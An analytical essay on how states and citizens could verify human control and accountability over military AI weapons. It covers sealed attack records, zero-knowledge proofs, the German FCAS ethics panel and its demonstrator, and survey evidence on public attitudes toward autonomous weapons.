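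Other proposals build the check into the weapon's hardware. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a chip on the drone that compares each manoeuvre with limits people set in advance and blocks any manoeuvre outside them, even without a radio link. When the link returns, the drone sends back a record of what the chip allowed and blocked. This would suit the ten-minute drone better than Altmann's scheme, which requires contact at the time of the attack.

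*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses tamper-resistant devices that could prove to another state that a military system follows agreed rules. A state could switch off a device that only reports, so a device that also enforces the rules would give a stronger guarantee. It is still unclear whether engineers can translate arms-control commitments into rules that a chip can check. A commitment to spare civilians, for example, is harder to translate than a simple limit on where a system may operate.

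### Zero-knowledge proofs

Opening a record even a year after an attack would show inspectors how well a drone's camera can see. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid some of this disclosure, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, you could prove to a colour-blind inspector that two balls that feel identical are different colours, one red and one green. The inspector shows you the balls, hides them behind their back, swaps them or not, and shows them again, and you say whether they were swapped. You can always tell if the colours differ, but if they were the same you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the inspector is convinced that the colours differ but still does not know which ball is red.

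A state could use a mathematical zero-knowledge proof to show that each of its 1,024 cryptographically committed records contains an operator's valid signature and that every command came before the corresponding launch, without revealing names or times. This should be practical with existing software because signatures and times are short. The cryptocurrency Zcash has used such proofs since 2016 to check payments while keeping the amounts secret.

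Proofs about video are much less practical. The computing required grows with the amount of data and the length of the calculation, and proving that a large neural network produced a given output from a video can take thousands of times as much computing as running the network. Proofs also need exact statements, such as "the command came before the launch". Nobody has an exact version of "the operator understood what was on the screen", and faster computers would not provide one. Even a valid proof does not show that the sealed data are true.

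In 2016 a team led by physicists at Princeton tested a physical version of the idea, as a step towards inspecting nuclear warheads. They used neutrons to check whether two arrangements of metal cubes matched, without revealing their structure.

### What exists in late 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a trial of the Gubrud–Altmann scheme on a weapon. In 2024 Altmann was still calling for simulations, hardware tests and a systematic study of how states might cheat. He sees no great technical hurdle, because armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks and hashing software is widely available. He also considers the additional cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. That is less plausible for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and flies once than for one that costs millions.

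Hash trees already work on a very large scale. Since 2013, public logs built on them have recorded the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so that anyone can look for forged ones. The main browsers reject certificates that are not in the logs, but a missile can be launched without being recorded. The same protection would require weapons that cannot fire until the recording system is working. An army would then worry that a broken recorder could disarm it in battle.

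No treaty requires such records either. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the UN's group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, calls for states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating possible violations, but it doesn't provide for outside inspectors or sealed records. A July 2026 draft included requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to a working paper by the ICRC (2026). In November, governments meeting in Geneva gave themselves two more years to draw up proposals, which may be binding or optional. Nearly 100 countries had pushed for binding rules, Mother Jones reports, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and decisions need everyone's agreement.

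### Why states refuse inspection

Most arms-control agreements have had no verification. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight, and others provided only for consultation or for reports that nobody checked. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) counts 33 treaties with verified compliance in the same database, or about a quarter. Seventeen of these date from the 1990s and none from the 2000s. New START, one of two from the 2010s, expired in February 2026. Both analyses came out of a two-day research event, so the categories may be rough.

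The inspectors usually worked for the other side, although Wan and colleagues describe the verification as independent. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, treaties between two countries relied on the parties to inspect each other 95 per cent of the time. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Treaties among many countries used an institution's inspectors about half the time, which is closer to what Altmann has in mind.

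The danger of a weapon only partly explains how strictly states verify limits on it. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms scored 59, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19. The paper attributes such differences mainly to the politics of the negotiations. For START, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted strict checks and were equally able to insist on them.

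Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain the refusals by a trade-off between transparency and security. In their model, a state considers breaking an agreement by secretly building new arms. Let λ be the chance that it succeeds within a given period, τ the chance that its rival detects a failed attempt, G what the state would gain from the arms, k the cost of trying, and S the most that the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. If we ignore the discount on future benefits, an agreement is possible only if

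[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the state's expected loss from cheating, since the reward ends if the new arms appear or the rival detects the attempt. The right side is its expected gain. With λ = 0.1, G = 50, k = 1 and S = 10, the gain is 4, so the rival has to detect at least a third of failed attempts. Inspections could achieve that, but they might also show the rival where to strike. If they reveal too much, no level of inspection is acceptable to both states.

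Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several cases. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without permission.

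Sealed records are meant to ease this trade-off. They could raise the chance of detection while sensitive data stay at home, at least until inspectors ask to see them. States also do not want to give up valuable civilian uses of a technology to limit its military ones, a problem that *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines. Sealed records avoid this problem because a rule about recording attacks would not affect a farmer's drone.

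But a camera's capabilities may need to stay secret for far longer than a year. The state could commit to each part of a record separately, then reveal the times and the video of the operator's hands while withholding the picture from the drone. Inspectors would then know that a person pressed the button, but not whether that person could have seen a school in the picture.

Altmann considers political will the main problem. Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead rivals that expect deception to risk an agreement with intensive verification. Willing states could also begin without the others. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* recommends the process that led to the ban on cluster munitions, in which a group of states set a deadline and gave no one a veto. The ban attracted 111 signatories, but the United States,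 Russia and China did not sign.

A state can seal its own records without a treaty. Altmann suggests that, until there is one, a trusted intermediary could hold the codes and confirm that a record is authentic. The Bundestag could similarly require the defence ministry to publish one root each day and let checkers with security clearances open randomly chosen records. The ministry already trusts these people with its secrets, so the fear of exposing secrets, which has ruined inspections between rivals, would matter much less. Years after a disputed strike, citizens could confirm that the checkers had used the root published on the day of the strike, but they would have to trust the checkers about what the record contained.

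## What the Future Combat Air System panel published and achieved

The FCAS working group discussed a weapon that existed only as a concept. It posted its agendas, lists of participants, minutes and slides on a public website, the FCAS Forum, which is a simpler kind of openness than sealed records. Outsiders can use these documents to follow three and a half years of debate and judge how close the group came to the analysis Koch wanted.

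### Seven meetings

The group began in January 2019, according to Koch and Grohs in *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*. FKIE proposed ethically aligned engineering as part of Germany's technology plan for FCAS, and Airbus proposed a joint working group. The members first met that September in Bad Aibling, Bavaria, where they decided to work openly and concentrate on engineering. Airbus and FKIE presented the group to the public on 14 May 2020. The defence news service Janes (2020) reported that the panel had 17 experts and would stay in place for the whole programme.

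FCAS Forum's *Experts panel*, a page of 16 short biographies, lists members including the novelist Nora Bossong, two theologians, the arms-control researchers Anja Dahlmann and Frank Sauer, and specialists from think tanks, political foundations and research centres. Four of the 16 worked for the founders. Koch came from Fraunhofer and the other three from Airbus: Bruno Fichefeux, its head of FCAS; Thomas Grohs, its chief architect; and Florian Keisinger, who ran the company's campaign for the project and opened meetings with Koch.

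Officials from the defence and foreign ministries also took part, and the president of Germany's foreign intelligence service attended twice. The table combines Koch and Grohs's chronology with the list of meetings in FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols*.

| Meeting | Main subjects | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2019 | The air force's needs, law, ethics | Agenda and participants |
| April 2020, online | Standards and certification | Missing from the website's list |
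| 1–2 October 2020 | Threats in 2040, values in design, the human in the loop | Agenda, participants, minutes |
| 30 April 2021, online | Airbus engineers' paper, first sketch of a demonstrator | Agenda, participants, minutes, slides |
| 1 October 2021 | UN talks on autonomous weapons, demonstrator | Agenda, participants, minutes |
| 28 October 2022 | The law of war in software, demonstrator, IEEE 7000 | Agenda, participants, minutes |
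| 31 March 2023 | Threats in 2040, demonstrator, IEEE 7000 | Agenda, participants, minutes, slides |

The panel's last published minutes are from 31 March 2023. Keisinger and Koch had planned two meetings a year, and the panel kept to this until October 2021 but then met only twice more. In November 2023, Airbus (2023) was still citing the panel as its way of building ethics and law into FCAS.

The minutes record disagreement. In October 2020 Koch argued for a high degree of automation against fast-moving threats, while the Catholic military bishop, Franz-Josef Overbeck, warned that the human decision-maker could disappear behind an autonomous system. Grohs suggested that the software could interrupt operators to make them question a decision, according to FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* (2020).

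The group raised good points on the two questions in Koch's proposal but published few answers. In March 2023 somebody asked who is responsible if the human in the loop makes a mistake. The reply was that there would be investigations, that failures could occur anywhere in the chain of command, and that the armed forces would have to develop new doctrines. Nobody seems to have listed who would answer for which decision. In October 2022 participants also asked what happens if communications fail, which is one of the hardest problems for technical controllability. The March 2023 minutes mention it again as an unsolved challenge. The group had set out in 2019 to define "guard rails" for FCAS, and at its last documented meeting it was still discussing the need to define them.

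### The Airbus engineers' paper

The group's first technical document, *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, came from Azzano, Boria and colleagues at Airbus. They identified eight uses for AI: planning missions, recognising targets, building a picture of the situation, steering swarms, assessing threats and aiming weapons, detecting cyberattacks, training operators, and cutting costs. They considered the last three relatively harmless, but rejected a strict division into acceptable and unacceptable uses because the uses depend on one another. If the software mistakes a truck for a launcher, for example, the error could pass into the picture of the situation and then into the mission plan.

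The engineers then tried out a checklist for trustworthy AI that an expert group had written for the European Commission. It has 131 questions in seven chapters, including one question on whether independent third parties can audit the system. The engineers applied the two chapters on transparency and accountability to one use, target recognition, and found about 90 per cent of the questions fully applicable.

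The paper's summary describes this as "full applicability" of the checklist, which goes well beyond what they tried. The five chapters they left for later include human oversight and technical robustness, the two closest to technical controllability. Even when a question applies, its answer may reflect badly on the project. The engineers commented on every question, but the shortened public version omits their comments, so readers cannot find out whether independent auditors would get access to the recognition software.

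When the group discussed the paper in April 2021, someone objected that the checklist applied to Facebook as much as to a weapon and that no design could be derived from it. According to the minutes on the FCAS Forum, the speaker wanted the group to study specific uses closely with the pilots and operators concerned.

### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

The group took this advice and decided to build the Ethical AI Demonstrator, a simulation in which people work with target-recognition software. Airbus contracted FKIE and a Munich software company, Data Machine Intelligence, to develop it. The goal was to lay the foundations for certifying FCAS and approving it on ethical grounds, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*.

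The user plays the operator of a drone that flies ahead of the main force to find the SA-22, a Russian air-defence system with 12 missiles and two guns on a heavy truck. The SA-22 can launch a missile only four to six seconds after detecting a target. It looks much like a construction vehicle, and its crew can hide the weapons under a tarpaulin. Some countries mount it on German trucks.

In the version that Koch set out in 2022, the task runs as follows:

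1. The user searches for enemy vehicles from the air, once without AI and once with it, so that the two can be compared.
2. The software marks the vehicles it has found and labels each with a type and a level of certainty. In an early mock-up, one label reads "SA22 (87%)".
3. The user can enlarge a vehicle and see which of its features led to the label.
4. The user can see which sensor tipped the scales, for instance the camera or the receiver for enemy signals, and how certain each result is.
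5. The software helps the user check the rules of engagement, as far as fixed rules can do this, and the user confirms having checked them.
6. The user decides whether the object is a hostile vehicle.

*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch et al., 2023) describes the software that the developers actually built. It plays an artificial video from an Airbus pilot-training system, in which military vehicles stand among civilian buildings. The user confirms or rejects each detection or marks it for further investigation. The paper mentions neither the sensor comparison nor the rules-of-engagement check, so the developers may not have built these steps by then.

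The features appear as a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the picture of the vehicle. A method called LIME produces it by making many altered copies of the picture, recording how the software's result changes, and fitting a simple model to estimate how much each part of the picture mattered. Suppose that hiding what look like missile tubes lowers the software's certainty from 87 to 40 per cent, while hiding the driver's cab lowers it only to 85. The heatmap would highlight the tubes. If it highlighted the mud beside the truck instead, the operator would have a good reason to distrust the label. But a heatmap cannot show whether the tubes hold missiles or are drainpipes.

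Airbus had supplied its recognition software as a black box, so FKIE, a co-founder of the panel, apparently had to explain the software without knowing its inner workings. The developers chose LIME because it does not require that knowledge.

Panel members gave useful criticism of the demonstrator during its development. The first sketch gave the user 30 seconds to decide. In April 2021 someone pointed out that a pilot usually has three to five seconds, which is too short to study an enlarged image, a heatmap and the rules of engagement. Others replied that better and earlier data should give operators more time, and that flying the aircraft would no longer be their main task.

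According to the FCAS Forum's (2021) minutes, members worried about the percentages in October 2021, because people disagree about whether 80 per cent is high and the rules of engagement will never specify a figure at which an operator may confirm a target. Members also asked why the software gave no reasons for its labels, which the heatmap later addressed in part. A more basic question was what ethical challenge the scenario posed, since the software only had to classify vehicles. The developers conceded that it is harder to judge whether something is a lawful target.

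The developers also reported that the German air force considered it hopeless to recognise the SA-22 in this scenario without AI. They meant this as a reason to use the software, but it also weakens the case for the human check. By the logic of the ResQu model, operators who cannot recognise the vehicle themselves will contribute little to the decision, unless the enlarged image or another sensor gives them information of their own.

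The demonstrator records how its users react, but Osswald and colleagues report no results, and nobody seems to have published any since. At the October 2021 meeting, someone had already asked whether such a tool reduces operators' errors and whether it creates new ones. The developers could have found out by having pilots search the same videos with and without AI, with some wrong labels planted among the right ones. Until someone runs such a test, there is no evidence that the heatmaps help operators catch the software's mistakes, and the heatmaps might make a wrong label more convincing.

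### IEEE 7000

The group also looked for a method that would cover the design of the whole system. IEEE 7000, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, prescribes a process for dealing with ethical concerns during a system's design, and its users choose the values. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna, explained the underlying method, value-based engineering, to the group in October 2020.

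A project first defines what belongs to the system and whom it affects, directly or indirectly. Those affected help identify the values at stake, up to 200 of them, and managers rank these values. Engineers then turn the most important values into technical requirements. A register records the decisions so that the project can revise them later.

For FCAS, one of the values might be the safety of civilians near a target. Engineers could turn this into a requirement that the software show its second-best guess whenever that guess is a civilian vehicle. A tester could check this easily, and after a wrong strike, investigators could look up who had accepted or dropped the requirement. The group saw this advantage too, noting in the FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022) that documentation makes it possible to analyse unforeseen events.

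Koch said in 2020 that the standard should "definitely be mapped to FCAS". By October 2022 the group thought that it might not be fully applicable, and that members could perhaps help shape a more suitable standard in the same series. According to the minutes of March 2023, the standard was first conceived for non-military uses. The speaker gave reasons for the imperfect fit, but the minutes do not list them.

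Some of the difficulties can be guessed from the discussion in 2020. Participants doubted that different cultures would arrive at the same values, that a long-term analysis could anticipate surprises, and that a project with a tight budget and schedule would take the time. These doubts apply to civilian products as well. The process also relies on consulting the people a system affects, which is harder for a military project. An air force will not invite enemy soldiers to a design workshop, and nobody could know in 2020 which villagers would live near a target in 2045. Someone would have to speak for them, and the group had members who might have done so, including the theologians and the peace researcher.

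### What outsiders could check

Measured against Koch's own adjectives, the group was much better at being visible than at being verifiable.

| Subject | What outsiders could see | What they could read of the reasoning | What they could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Dates, agendas, participants | Many arguments, but often not who made them | Nothing |
| Airbus paper | A shortened version | The method, but not the answers to the checklist | Nothing |
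| Demonstrator | Descriptions and screenshots | Most of the design | Neither the recognition software nor user data |
| IEEE 7000 | That the group had doubts | Hardly any of the reasons | Nothing |

Part of this was unavoidable. FCAS was still in its technology phase and its drones did not exist yet, so nobody could measure how quickly an operator could abort an attack by one. But the group could have published the full Airbus paper, the users' reactions and the objections to IEEE 7000 without revealing anything about a finished weapon. The full paper may have contained company secrets, but it is hard to see how publishing objections to a public standard would have helped an enemy.

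France instead has an ethics committee within its defence ministry. A participant in the October 2020 meeting remarked that about 80 per cent of the committee's members came from the ministry and that outsiders had seen little of its work. In April 2021, however, the committee published an opinion advising France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons and to set conditions for partly autonomous ones. This gave citizens a position they could hold their government to. The German group published its discussions, so citizens could follow its members' arguments, but it apparently published no comparable recommendations.

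### Independence

Fraunhofer FKIE called the panel "independent" when it announced the panel's founding. But Airbus was the main German contractor for FCAS, and Fraunhofer's defence institutes had joined the industrial consortium. According to Koch and Grohs, FKIE had also informally represented the defence ministry in debates about armed drones since 2014. Airbus then commissioned the demonstrator, supplied its central component and employed three of the seven developers named on the 2023 paper. At the last documented meeting, six of the 29 named participants came from Airbus or Fraunhofer, and seven more came from ministries, the air force or the intelligence service.

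The founders responded to this concern by saying that the members were unpaid and bound only by their conscience. In FCAS Forum's *Interview with Prof. Reimund Neugebauer, President of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, and Dirk Hoke*, Neugebauer added that the group discussed issues critically, from different standpoints, and made its minutes public. Hoke, then head of Airbus's defence division, said they had wanted to involve people who could lay the groundwork for FCAS and ultimately make decisions. Fichefeux wrote on the panel's website that the project needed people with a more critical perspective.

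The criticism in the minutes suggests that members spoke freely. Unpaid members also have no fee to lose if they displease a sponsor. But freedom to speak does not give members access to source code, and the published documents mention no right for the panel to inspect test data, hire its own engineers or delay a design decision. The founders chose whom to invite, and both had something to gain from a favourable result. Hoke said that FCAS had to be exportable to be economical, and Neugebauer expected that showing responsible use of AI in defence would greatly benefit commercial products.

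Hoke's point about decision-makers is still good. An outside auditor can find a fault but cannot redesign the aircraft, while Grohs could take an objection from a meeting straight to his engineers. The panel was well placed to advise Airbus but badly placed to assure the public that Airbus had followed the advice. To do both, a project would need a second body to check whether the advice was followed.

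### The end of the joint fighter

The engineers never got far enough to show whether they would have followed the advice. Rinke reported that in early June 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron dropped the joint fighter after concluding that they could not break months of deadlock over the €100 billion project. Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain, and the French manufacturer Dassault had quarrelled over control and specifications. The two air forces also wanted different aircraft, because France needed one that could land on a carrier and deliver nuclear weapons and Germany did not. Merz had questioned whether a new crewed fighter made sense for Germany at all.

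The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, blamed the companies in November and insisted the governments were not responsible. According to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*, he also said the project had begun with too much attention to its "ideological superstructure" and too little to its organisation and contracts. He probably meant the symbolism of Franco-German friendship, not the ethics panel. His own government was involved, so he had an obvious interest in blaming industry, but Rinke's account also centres on the dispute between the companies.

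None of the reported causes involves AI ethics or the panel, so the fighter's end is not evidence that the panel failed or that a more thorough public analysis would have saved the aircraft. The panel's record does show that a defence company, two ministries and an intelligence chief can discuss a weapon critically and publish much of what was said, with no sign that this harmed anyone's security. It shows little about whether a public analysis of controllability and accountability would work, because nobody completed one for FCAS.

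Macron confirmed in July that France and Germany had stopped joint work on the aircraft and its engine but would continue to cooperate on other elements, including the combat cloud, which may keep the name FCAS. France is developing its own fighter. Germany plans to decide in the first quarter of 2027 whether to join the British-Italian-Japanese fighter programme or build an aircraft with an Airbus-led group of companies.

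Fraunhofer continues the research under the name Future Air Combat Technologies (FACT). Its undated web page keeps much of the panel's vocabulary, including technical controllability, traceability and "ethical and legal compliance by design". It also repeats Koch's view that responsibility has to go beyond a human in the loop. The participants are research institutions, government agencies and "other partners". The older FCAS page by Fraunhofer VVS named the working group and described its membership, but the FACT page mentions no panel, members or public minutes. Fraunhofer may be planning to add them, or the public part of the experiment may have ended with the panel.

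## Does political acceptability depend on such analysis?

The end of the joint fighter does not test Koch's prediction that military AI will struggle for support without a public analysis. Testing it requires distinguishing political acceptability from acceptance, as German writers on technology often do. A project has political acceptability if its supporters can justify it to citizens and their representatives. It has acceptance if people support it or at least put up with it. A government may have good reasons for a drone that most voters dislike. Voters may also be enthusiastic about a drone whose makers never checked whether anyone could stop it.

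Koch wrote about what can be "implemented", which is mainly a matter of acceptance. The argument behind the prediction seems to be this:

1. Military AI projects run for decades and need lasting public consent and money.
2. People consent only if they are confident that humans stay in control and answer for errors.
3. Official assurances alone cannot give them that confidence.
4. So such projects need an analysis that the public can see and check.

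Koch never spelled out these steps. The conclusion also depends on assuming that the same consent couldn't be secured more easily, for example through a popular minister, a frightening enemy or ignorance of how the weapon works.

A ministry that wants to justify a weapon has to give reasons for believing that people can control it, and its own assurance is a weak reason if nobody else may check. In 1795, Immanuel Kant proposed a related test, that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if those pursuing it could not openly admit its principle. A ministry can pass this test and still keep a drone's radio frequencies secret, because the test concerns principles, not technical details. Justifying a weapon therefore seems to require an honest analysis and an independent check, but not a check that every citizen could repeat.

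### Money without an analysis

Koch made the prediction in 2020 and 2021, so German budgets since then are a reasonable test of the first premise. In June 2021 the Bundestag's budget committee cleared about €4.5 billion for FCAS, when the ethics panel had produced only one technical paper. A year later the Bundestag amended the constitution to create a €100 billion fund for the armed forces, part of it intended for FCAS. Of the 683 deputies who voted, 567 were in favour, although nobody had completed the kind of analysis Koch wanted.

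Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed German opinion on defence. In the monthly ARD-DeutschlandTrend poll, support for sending weapons to Ukraine rose from about 20 per cent at the start of February to about 60 per cent a month later. Fear of an enemy apparently did more to win public consent than any engineering report could have. Such consent was enough to release the money, though it may not last as long as a weapon does.

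Automated air defence is an older counterexample, since governments' decisions to adopt and keep it did not depend on a public analysis of who controls the system. Phalanx, a ship's gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and the German air force has operated Patriot batteries since the late 1980s. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) lists both among the weapons that can already fire without human input. Governments kept Patriot after the friendly-fire deaths of 2003, and Germany ordered more batteries in 2024.

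Ignorance may explain part of this. Sauer, a member of the FCAS panel, recalls that some governments in UN talks tried to keep such systems out of the debate on autonomy by classifying them as merely automatic. But the systems' task is also unusually limited. In the interview *If you do without superior technologies*, published by Ethics and Armed Forces, Koch describes a frigate whose defences against low-flying missiles run fully automatically. The commander is responsible for switching them on, and would not do so during Kiel Week, a maritime festival on the German coast.

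Citizens can judge the rule for shipboard air defence without any test data, because the targets are missiles and the crew is defending itself. They cannot so easily judge a drone that hunts for trucks near villages. Air defence is therefore good evidence against the claim that all military AI needs a public analysis, but weaker evidence about automated attack.

### Germany's dispute over armed drones

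The first premise fits better where a single party can block a project. Germany debated for about nine years whether to arm its remotely piloted drones. In 2013 the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, spoke in favour of armed drones, but the coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats that took office that December agreed to examine the legal and ethical questions first. The ministry later chose the Israeli Heron TP, but the Social Democrats stopped the contract in 2017. In 2018 the Bundestag's budget committee approved leasing drones that could carry weapons, but without the weapons.

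In 2020 the ministry organised public discussions, and the Bundestag's defence committee heard outside experts. The ministry promised that armed drones would fly only under a Bundestag mandate, that a person would decide on every strike, and that crews would work in the region of the mission instead of at a base in Germany. These promises addressed the fear that Germany would copy the American practice of killing suspects far from any battlefield.

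In December 2020 the promises were not yet enough to win the consent of the Social Democrats, who asked for more debate. Their co-leader Norbert Walter-Borjans argued that the line between protecting soldiers and killing by joystick was very thin. The party's defence spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, who had supported arming the drones, resigned from that post.

After the 2021 election, a new coalition led by the Social Democrats agreed to allow armed drones under "binding and transparent" conditions and rejected killings outside the law. On 6 April 2022 the responsible committees approved the purchase of 140 missiles for about €150 million.

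The committees voted six weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which probably made the vote easier. But the coalition had published its agreement three months before the invasion, so the war cannot explain the change of policy. Rules of use apparently helped the reluctant Social Democrats agree, although their new position as the leading party in government may have mattered as much.

The case supports a weaker version of Koch's claim. The politicians argued about who may order a strike, where the crew sits and which killings are forbidden. They settled the dispute with published rules and parliamentary mandates. Their consent did not depend on outsiders testing whether an operator could abort an attack over a jammed radio link. They had less reason to ask for such tests with a remotely piloted drone. If a drone chose its own targets, the promise that a person decides on every strike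 would be much harder to believe without evidence.

### What changes people's minds

Most people oppose autonomous weapons when pollsters describe them in general terms. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports a poll of 20,505 adults in 28 countries, taken a year before the invasion. On average, 61 per cent opposed the use of such weapons and 21 per cent supported it.

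Opponents could choose from a list of reasons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021), 66 per cent of them said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53 per cent that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42 per cent that they might fail technically. Since 61 per cent of respondents were opponents, roughly a third of all respondents both opposed the weapons and cited accountability. This is weaker support for the second premise than it may seem, because people who tick a reason on a list would not necessarily change their minds if somebody dealt with it.

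Surveys that ask more detailed questions find milder opposition. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including Germany, in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. That system got the lowest rating in every country, so human control matters to people. Yet its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

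The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so the difference from the earlier poll may not be due to the war in Ukraine. A "defence system" also sounds more acceptable than an autonomous weapon. Jungherr and colleagues did find that Germans who distrusted Russia were more favourable to military AI, but the effect was small, at 0.04 points for each step on the seven-point trust scale. Someone with no trust in Russia would score about a quarter of a point higher than an otherwise similar person with complete trust.

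General attitudes mattered much more. Each additional point of belief that AI benefits society went with 0.45 points more support for its military use, and each additional point of willingness to use military force went with 0.17 points more. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to support for the six uses together, but it went with clearly lower support for the fully autonomous one. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they feared that rivals would have it. A survey taken at one time cannot establish causes. Still, a report on a particular drone is unlikely to change whether people think AI benefits society or war is sometimes necessary.

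Experiments can isolate the effect of control, accountability or accuracy by giving otherwise similar people different information. The most relevant one is by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?* They asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated operation against insurgents in a Nigerian village. A commander could send a drone whose pilot chose the target remotely or one whose software chose it. Participants said which they preferred after learning different things about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents:

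| What participants learned | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the size of the risk | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | About 13% |
| The same risk, and officers will answer for unlawful killings | No significant difference from the row above |
| The autonomous drone is slightly less risky | About 61% |
| The autonomous drone is much less risky | About 66% |

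The first percentage was published, and the others are estimates from the published odds ratios. A modest advantage in accuracy multiplied the odds of choosing the autonomous drone by about ten. A larger advantage added little, and roughly a third of participants still wanted a human pilot despite the greater risk to civilians.

Naming accountable officers had no detectable effect. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 5 percentage points but was unlikely to miss one of 20. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone. They were no less likely than the others to choose the autonomous drone. Participants who explained their choice in their own words wrote mostly about whether a machine could tell civilians from fighters, and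 rarely mentioned responsibility.

A promise that officers will be held accountable is also an official assurance, so participants may not have believed it. If so, the result would support Koch's third premise while seeming to contradict the second. The experiment cannot show whether participants disbelieved the promise or did not care about accountability.

Most research on opinions about drone strikes concerns the United States, as *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) points out. But accuracy seems to affect opinion in other countries too. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues) reports a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Whether the enemy was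 a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

Michael Horowitz reported in Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that public support also rises when researchers present the weapons as more militarily necessary. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue that the stability of people's attitudes depends on the strength of their moral conviction and on whether they care about the weapon's inherent nature or its results. An analysis could reassure someone who worries that a drone will hit a bus, but it would do little for someone who thinks no machine should ever decide to kill, however well it works.

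The second premise is therefore only partly right. People rate a weapon lower when nobody supervises it, but in experiments they respond most to how often it kills the wrong people. An analysis of abort commands and chains of responsibility that left out error rates would omit the information most likely to affect support.

### Does anyone need to check?

Many writers assume the third premise. In *The Backlash Against Military AI*, Jeroudi (2025) argues that secrecy in military AI research has weakened public trust and that more transparency would help restore it. The argument is plausible, but Jeroudi does not test it.

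In the closest experiment, reported in *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, Lushenko (2022) asked 555 Americans to rate, from 1 to 10, the moral legitimacy of a strike in which a fictional country's drone kills a terrorist and one civilian. Some participants read that the country lets its allies approve its strikes, and others read that it consults nobody. Allied approval raised the rating by nearly one point for a country that used drones only as a battlefield tactic. It brought no such gain for a country that had made drones central to its security policy and based them around the world.

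Allied approval differs from public verifiability in two ways. Allies decide before a strike whether it should happen, whereas a checker tests a ministry's claims about a weapon. Allies are also not especially independent, since they may want the same terrorist dead. None of these surveys or experiments tested whether people trust a weapon more when outsiders can verify the claims about it.

Such an experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could describe the same drone to four groups. The first would read only the ministry's promise that an operator can always stop it. The second would read that independent engineers with security clearances had confirmed the promise, and the third that universities had repeated the tests and published the data. The fourth would read that the engineers had found the abort command unreliable in 3 of 100 sets of conditions and that the ministry had banned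 attacks in those conditions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference between two groups, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each, or 6,300 in all, which is fewer than Jungherr and colleagues surveyed.

Civil aviation suggests that the second group might be nearly as confident as the third. Ansgar Rieks, a retired German air force general interviewed alongside Koch by Ethics and Armed Forces, explains that aviation makes failures of safety-critical parts extremely unlikely and insures the remaining risk. Passengers rely on regulators, and on investigators who publish their findings after a crash, without asking to see the engine tests.

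The public came to trust aviation after millions of safe flights, and passengers choose to fly. An automated weapon may have no comparable record when a government first wants to use it, and civilians near its targets cannot choose whether to be exposed to it. The comparison is a better argument for independent checkers who must publish their findings than for trusting a ministry's word.

### Panels, delays and bad news

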